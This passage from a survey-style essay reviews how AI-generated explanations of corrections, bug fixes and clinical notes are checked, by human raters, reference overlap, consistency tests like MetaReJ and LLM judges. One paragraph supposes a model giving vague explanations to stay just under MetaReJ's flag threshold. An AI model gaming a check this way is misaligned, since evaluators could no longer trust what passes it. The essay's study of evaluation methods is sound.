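A longer list of acceptable facts solves only part of the problem. Science teachers spent several months rating 126,000 facts on a four-level scale from "irrelevant" to "core", and found about 18 relevant facts per question that the reference explanations didn't use. But two teachers rating the same fact chose the same level only 61% of the time (kappa 0.46). Some wanted fuller explanations than others. The researchers averaged each pair of ratings and rounded up, so a fact could count as relevant even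 if one teacher had called it irrelevant.

The teachers also found it difficult to judge a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation. Raters who label claims one at a time should therefore see the whole explanation. Their list should specify what an explanation has to convey, but not how. For example, an explanation of *einen* needs to mention the accusative, but it could do so by calling *Termin* the direct object or by saying that *machen* takes the accusative.

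### Experts and lay raters

The choice of raters can affect the result as much as the protocol does. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked 9 AI experts and 11 lay people to rate answers to users' questions about two prediction programs, one for loan applications and one for diabetes risk. For each of 20 questions, the raters saw one answer from a fixed template and one that an OpenAI model had written from the same information.

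On a five-point scale for factual correctness, the experts gave the templates 4.54 on average and the model 3.82. The lay raters gave the templates 3.59 and the model 3.79, but this difference was small enough to be chance. It is safer to conclude that the lay raters didn't notice the drop in accuracy that the experts saw.

The gap was largest for explanations of which factors had influenced a prediction. For these, the model had to describe a bar chart from text, and it sometimes got the direction of the bars wrong. Experts rated the model's answers 2.35, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Lay raters gave the model's answers 3.29 but still preferred them to the templates overall. Across the whole study, both groups also found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates.

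However, expertise didn't produce consistent ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.018 for the experts' ratings of factual correctness and 0.036 for the lay raters', even though Feustel and colleagues included only the three people in each group who agreed most. Alpha is also lower when most ratings are similar, and the experts rated nearly all the templates highly. They agreed most, at 0.295, on the explanations of influential factors, where the model made its most obvious mistakes.

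### Missing context

Even professionals can't judge a claim if they lack the facts it depends on. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, January 2026) reports a survey of 27 software researchers and practitioners about boundaries, which are points where a small change in a program's input changes its behaviour. For instance, an email checker accepts an address with one dot between two letters but rejects it with two. Participants took 65 minutes on average to rate 20 short explanations of such boundaries written by GPT-4.1.

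The average ratings were 3.8 out of 5 for correctness and 3.7 for completeness, but many participants commented that they couldn't tell whether an explanation was right. Some wanted a reference to the relevant standard. Others objected that a date can't have a negative year, although the program's language allows it. The researchers had deliberately withheld the language and the code, so even a careful rater may mark a true explanation false.

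One error could be spotted without extra context. GPT-4.1 wrote that changing the year from 199 to 200 lengthened the year in the output from three digits to four. The outputs, printed just above the explanation, were 0199-08-05 and 0200-08-05, which both have four-digit years. The median correctness rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, so at least half the participants did not mark the explanation incorrect.

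### Gaps that readers don't see

People can notice that a step is missing. In the experiments summarized in *Explanatory Completeness*, participants read chains of causes and effects and could detect when a chain had a break in the middle.

Korman and Khemlani (2018) argue in *How people detect incomplete explanations* that readers build a mental model of an explanation as they go, and feel that it is complete if everything fits into a single model. A chain in which A causes B and B causes C fits easily. Two separate statements, such as A causes C and B causes C, require two models, so they seem less complete.

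They tested this with imaginary devices and creatures, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one chain, releasing a valve makes a "Zindo" engage a pump, and engaging the pump makes the Zindo narrow an aperture. In the second experiment, 50 participants rated such chains 3.26 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 2.83 for explanations with two separate causes of one effect and 2.64 for those with one cause of two separate effects. All three kinds had two statements, so length can't explain the difference. *New theory on explanatory completeness* describes later experiments, which also found that people prefer explanations that fit into one model.

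If the theory is right, readers can miss an omission in a fluent explanation because it leaves no break in the reasoning. Suppose a model explains the German correction by saying, "*Machen* takes a direct object, so *Termin* is in the accusative, so its masculine article has to be *einen*." Each step follows from the last, and nothing indicates that the verb has moved or that the noun now has a capital letter. An explanation of all three edits would be a series of unconnected reasons, which readers might find less complete even though it covers more. Nobody appears to have tested this on corrections, and the differences in the experiments were modest. Still, raters have good reason to work from a list and the two versions of the sentence, because they may not be able to tell from the explanation alone that anything is missing.

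### When the raters couldn't have done the task

The language teachers who checked GPT-4's grammar explanations could have corrected the sentences themselves. Nguyen Tung and colleagues' raters didn't need that ability, because they had the developers' fix. When a model repairs a proof or a program that no available rater understands, and there is no accepted fix to consult, the raters can't complete the protocol's first step, which is to list the reasons an explanation should give.

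The raters can still list the edits, repeat calculations, look up citations and run tests. These checks will catch many false statements, but they can't establish that the model has diagnosed the error correctly. The raters should mark a diagnosis they can't verify "impossible to judge". If they have to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", both may accept whatever is well written, and their agreement will look like evidence that the diagnosis is correct. One person whom Akbarova and colleagues interviewed found that even simple clarifications built confidence when the topic was unfamiliar, which is when a reader is least able to check them.

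Specialists can divide up an explanation that is too broad for any one of them, but somebody still has to check that the parts fit together. Length is a problem even for experts. If a chain of thought contains 1,000 claims and each takes a minute to check, two raters who each check every claim will need more than 33 hours in total. Checking a random sample of 50 claims would give them a rough idea of how many are false. But if the argument fails because of a single false claim, they have a 95% chance of missing it.

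## Checking explanations automatically

Programmers in Nguyen Tung and colleagues' study spent about three minutes on each explanation of a bug fix, or 178 hours in total. Automatic methods take far less time, but each needs a resource such as an explanation written by an expert, a buggy program that it can rewrite and run, or a second model to act as judge.

### Overlap with a reference explanation

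The oldest methods measure how much wording the model's explanation shares with a reference explanation. Suppose the reference is "*Termin* is masculine and accusative, so the article is *einen*." If the model's explanation differs only in saying "feminine" instead of "masculine", nine of its ten words match. The explanation "*Machen* needs a direct object, and *der*-nouns then take *einen*" is true and gives both reasons, but only two of its ten words match.

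BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Its precision is the average similarity for the words in the model's explanation, and its recall is the average for the words in the reference. This helps it recognize paraphrases, but it helps much less in catching the reversed fact, because "masculine" and "feminine" appear in nearly the same contexts and so get similar numbers.

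Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations*, used BERTScore to compare explanations of corrections to learners' English with references written by two native speakers. The models explained their corrections either freely or with each edit inserted into the prompt in turn, similar to GEE's list of edits. Four people also rated explanations for validity (whether the grammar they described was accurate and useful) and for coverage of the corrections.

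| Model and method | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | Validity (people) | Coverage (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free | 62.1 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| ChatGPT, edits inserted | 83.2 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, free | 61.2 | 79.4 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5, edits inserted | 81.2 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 100.0 |

Despite their names, BERTScore's precision and recall are poor measures of correctness and completeness here. Inserting the edits raised ChatGPT's precision by 21 points but its human-rated validity by only 3.5. Its recall rose by 6 points, while its human-rated coverage rose by more than 22. ChatGPT also scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on BERTScore, although people found GPT-3.5's explanations more valid. The comparison with human ratings is loose because people rated a different sample of essays, but it gives no reason to trust BERTScore.

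### Looking for contradictions

Another approach needs no reference. It questions the model further and looks for contradictions. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, asks the same question several times and compares the answers. But a model that has misunderstood a bug may repeat the same mistake every time. MetaReJ, the method that Nguyen Tung and colleagues built for explanations of program repairs, therefore changes the program as well:

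1. It rewrites the buggy program in many ways. Some rewrites keep the bug, such as turning a series of conditions into nested ones. Others introduce a different bug, for example by replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". MetaReJ runs the available tests to confirm this. A variant with the same bug should fail the same tests as the original, and a variant with a different bug should fail different ones.
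2. It selects five variants of each kind, choosing ones that are unlike each other.
3. It shows the repair model its original patch and asks it to explain how to fix each variant.
4. It asks the same model whether each of these ten new explanations applies to the original program. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".
5. It counts the violations. An explanation for a variant with the same bug should apply to the original, and an explanation for a different bug should not. Each wrong answer scores 1 and each "not sure" scores 0.5. If the average is above 0.5, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

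The researchers tested this on their 1,756 labelled explanations from three repair systems. The last column of the table follows from their other figures.

| Repair system | Explanations | Incorrect | Precision | Recall | MCC | Incorrect among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 431 | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 72% |
| ReInFix | 711 | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 42% |
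| MORepair | 614 | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 50% |

Precision averages 0.92 and recall 0.64 across the three systems. Flagging every explanation would already give a precision of 0.69, which makes the 0.92 less impressive. DrHall, a rival method, flagged 98% of ThinkRepair's incorrect explanations with a precision of 0.87, but it also flagged almost all the correct ones.

This shows in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the flags follow the human labels, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. DrHall scored −0.06 on ThinkRepair. MetaReJ averaged 0.39, well above every other method but still a weak correlation on the researchers' own scale. About half of the explanations MetaReJ didn't flag were incorrect, so it is more useful for discarding explanations than for approving them.

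MetaReJ fails when a model is consistently wrong. One Java function for generating random strings crashed because it never checked whether a list of characters was empty or missing. ThinkRepair wrongly attributed the crash to the use of "and" instead of "or". For a variant with the same bug, it gave the same explanation and marked it as applying to the original function. For a variant with a different bug, it gave a different explanation and correctly marked it as not applying to the original. These answers were consistent, so MetaReJ accepted the wrong explanation.

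A model that gave vaguer explanations could also avoid being flagged. If it explained every variant with "fix the faulty logic" and always answered "yes", it would be wrong only about the five variants with a different bug. Its score would be exactly 0.5, which is too low for a flag.

A more basic limitation is that the prompts never include the explanation under test. They contain the original program, its patch, the variants and the new explanations. MetaReJ therefore tests whether the model understands the bug, and uses this as a proxy for whether its explanation was right. A model that understood the bug would pass even if its explanation included a false sentence, like the one about *möchte*, or left something out. The human labels also covered only correctness, not completeness.

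### Testing whether an explanation is useful

An explanation that correctly identifies a bug should help someone fix it. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested this on 12 bugs they had translated from Java into Python. They gave three models different combinations of information, such as the code, the failing test and the error message, and had them explain each failure. They scored every explanation on six yes-or-no criteria, then asked the same model for a fix.

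When DeepSeek-V3.2 received three kinds of information, 89% of its fixes passed with explanations from the highest-scoring quarter, and 34% passed with explanations from the lowest-scoring quarter. Without an explanation, 50% passed. A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none, although the 50% figure comes from just 36 attempts.

The difference between the quarters probably overstates how much the explanations helped. An easy bug is easier to explain and to fix, and a model that has seen the code and the failing test has an advantage at both. A fix also only had to pass the one test that revealed the bug. Even a fix that works in every case doesn't prove the explanation true, because the model may have ignored the explanation or worked around a false statement in it.

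Kaneko and Okazaki tried a similar test for grammar. They gave models eight example corrections, with explanations written by people or by a model. On one set of essays, ChatGPT's own corrections scored 55.2 when it had seen human explanations, 54.9 with a model's, and 52.3 with none. They conclude that the model's explanations were as good as the human ones. But they didn't try false explanations, which might have helped just as much.

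A still more indirect test uses a model's skill at repairing programs to estimate how well it explains mistakes. *Using Program Repair as a Proxy for Language Models' Feedback Ability in Programming Education* (2024) found that models better at repairing students' programs also tended to explain the mistakes more accurately and completely. This could help a teacher choose a model, but it can't identify which of that model's explanations are wrong. The relationship is also unreliable. In Yoshida and colleagues' study, GPT-5 repaired nearly all the quantum programs, but the raters rejected most of its explanations of what the repairs had changed.

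### Judges that approve too much

An LLM judge needs only the material and some written criteria, and it can assess correctness and completeness separately. Porbeck and colleagues compared three LLM judges with 12 people, mostly computer science students, who had each marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. The table also shows how often a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the people.

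| Criterion | Average agreement of the three judges with people | Agreement from always answering "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74% | 78% |
| Suggests a usable next step | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

The last column casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. Grok-4.1-fast passed every explanation for usable next steps, and its 90% agreement was the highest of the three judges on that criterion. The study contained hardly any bad explanations, so it couldn't show whether the judges recognize them. Its consistency figures imply that at least half of the people passed every one of the 24 explanations on each of the first three criteria.

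In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model also judged the feedback. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid, either because it was wrong or because it described code that wasn't there. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

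Overall accuracy doesn't show this. A judge with those rates would be correct about 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be correct 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy would be only about 82%, so anyone who chose a judge by accuracy would pass over the one that caught the most invalid feedback.

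Using more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%.

Jain and colleagues had more success in correcting the overall estimate. Suppose a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and the judge accepts a share a of the valid feedback and rejects a share r of the invalid. Then:

Share approved = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

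If a judge approves 95% of a model's feedback and has an a of 0.97 and an r of 0.25, then g is about 0.91. The researchers estimated the judges' rates from human labels for five models and predicted the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. But the result is sensitive to those rates, and g would fall to 0.87 if a were 0.98 instead of 0.97. The correction also can't be used to identify which pieces of feedback are wrong, which a student needs to know.

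A judge can also mark down a good explanation because the reference it is compared with is poor. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside a language model. Their judge compared each description with the best-known existing description of the feature, which might be "city names", for example. The judge's scores agreed with people's 81.25% of the time.

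The researchers also tested the descriptions without the judge. They had another model predict from each description where the feature would be active, then measured how well the predictions matched the real activity. Descriptions from the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1 on this test and the references scored 43.3, although the judge had given the Llama descriptions 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the references. A low score from this judge can therefore mean that a description is wrong, or only that it differs from a reference that was no better.

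### Planted errors and planted omissions

The judges in these studies mostly assessed what an explanation contained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested whether models can also find what is missing. They used WordNet, a lexical database, to get lists of English words that share a meaning. They left some lists unchanged, added two wrong words to others, and removed two correct words from the rest. A model then reviewed each list and proposed words to remove or add.

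| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unsupported additions per untouched list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more missing words, mostly because it proposed many more words. A few of its additions may have been correct, since WordNet lacks some synonyms. Still, the model isn't much help as a reviewer when it adds five or six words to a list that needs none.

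Missing entries are harder for a judge to check than false ones, because the judge has to come up with a missing entry before it can check it. Chen and colleagues show that this is true even for a judge that could assess any word perfectly. If two possible answer lists differ only in words the judge never comes up with, it can't tell which list is right. When a judge only deletes entries, repeated review removes more false entries each time but leaves every omission, so omissions can make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

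The Qwen models are now old, and the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1. It caught 86% of the wrong words and restored 57% of the missing ones. They also tried lists that needed no knowledge of vocabulary. They gave the model 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught 94% of the wrong entries but restored only 64% of the missing ones, even though every missing word was among the 15.

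GPT-5.1 also proposed additions to 84% of the untouched vocabulary lists and 54% of the untouched rule-based ones. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which leaves −27 points for omissions in the vocabulary task and +9 in the rule-based task. This correction is too harsh because any added word counts as a false alarm, while only the particular missing word counts as a success, which is much less likely to happen by chance. The negative figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing, but with so many false alarms, an addition from it is weak evidence that something was missing.

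### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in a task closer to judging an explanation. Some doctors use software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. The researchers collected transcripts and accurate notes, then made flawed copies of notes by removing, adding or altering one fact in each. Their evaluation used 293 omissions, 202 additions and alterations, and 112 intact notes.

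They tried eight designs for a judge, all with the same model from the GPT family. In every design, the judge checked whether the transcript supported the note, and in some it also checked whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it did this once or eight times.

The researchers first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Asking explicitly about missing information helped a little.

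In practice, a judge sees one note without the paired version. The best score-based design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 32% of the intact ones. Changing the wording, taking more votes and using a program to rewrite prompts all failed to produce a usable detector.

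The weakness appears in more than one family of models. With a Gemini model as the judge, two of the designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. In a smaller test set, more reasoning raised one GPT design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on additions rose even more.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. That was a different task, however, and Fox and colleagues didn't test people on their own notes.

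### Turning omissions into questions about what is there

The two methods that worked ask about each fact instead of asking "Is anything missing?" In one, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes weak items and grades the rest by clinical importance. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The other method puts similar instructions in a single prompt and lets the model reason at length.

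| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, average of eight | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Overall yes or no, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate decision on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods miss most of the flawed notes. When the first flags a note, it also identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, which a doctor can check at once. The second gives only a score below 10. It also needs a new cutoff for each kind of note, because only 56% of the real notes that came from commercial products and had no known fault scored 10.

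The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On the smaller test set, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 at distinguishing notes with an omission from intact ones. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63. Having it decide on each fact separately raised it to 0.79.

Averaging those decisions would lose much of the benefit. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. On the smaller set, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

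The test may favour the first method because the researchers also began building the test by listing the facts in a transcript. They point out that a much cruder method, with its own prompts and list, was about as good at telling flawed notes from intact ones. They also asked a doctor to review ten notes on which the first method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and the doctor agreed with the first method every time. The doctor was one of the researchers but didn't know which verdict came from which method.

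Both methods did worst when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt flagged only 7% of these cases, and the critical-fact rule flagged none. This may be less of a failure than it seems, since a reader could still find the fact.

### Corrections come with a list of edits

Neither study tested explanations of corrections. Part of the problem is easier there than with medical transcripts, which don't come with a list of the facts that matter. A program can compare the two versions of a sentence and list the edits, so the judge doesn't have to identify them.

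The program should list the edits even if the judge can read both versions. In AbsenceBench, by Fox and colleagues, models compared an original document with an edited copy. They found insertions easily but did far worse at finding deletions. They improved when the researchers put markers where text had been deleted. A list of edits gives a judge similar markers.

For the German sentence, an evaluator could ask separately whether the explanation accounts for the move of *machen*, for *einen* and for the capital letter. The answers for the invented explanation should be "no", "yes" and "yes". Because judges approve things readily, the evaluator could also require a quotation with every "yes" and have a program check that the quoted words appear in the explanation. The clinical results suggest that separate questions will work better than asking a judge to score the whole list at once, although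 the difference may be small with only three edits.

A judge would still have to think of the reasons for the edits, such as the gender and case behind *einen*. It could list the reasons it expects before it reads the explanation, as the clinical method listed facts before it was given the note. But those facts were all in the transcript, whereas the reason for *einen* isn't in either version of the sentence. If the judge doesn't know that *Termin* is masculine, or forgets about case, its list will leave out the same reason as the explanation. A fixed set of reasons like the one in *ArabiGEE* avoids this, but somebody has to write it.

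For a large patch, a judge also has to decide which edits matter. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes that lacked a useful but inessential fact, they caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of the intact notes, because good notes leave such facts out. A judge that required an explanation for every renamed variable would reject many good explanations for the same reason.

Models agree little on which details are important unless someone defines importance. Two models that graded the same clinical details without a rubric agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though the models and details were also different. A rubric for patches might count any change to a password check as critical and ignore formatting changes.

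Causes inside the model appear on neither list, so a judge can't check in this way whether an explanation leaves them out.
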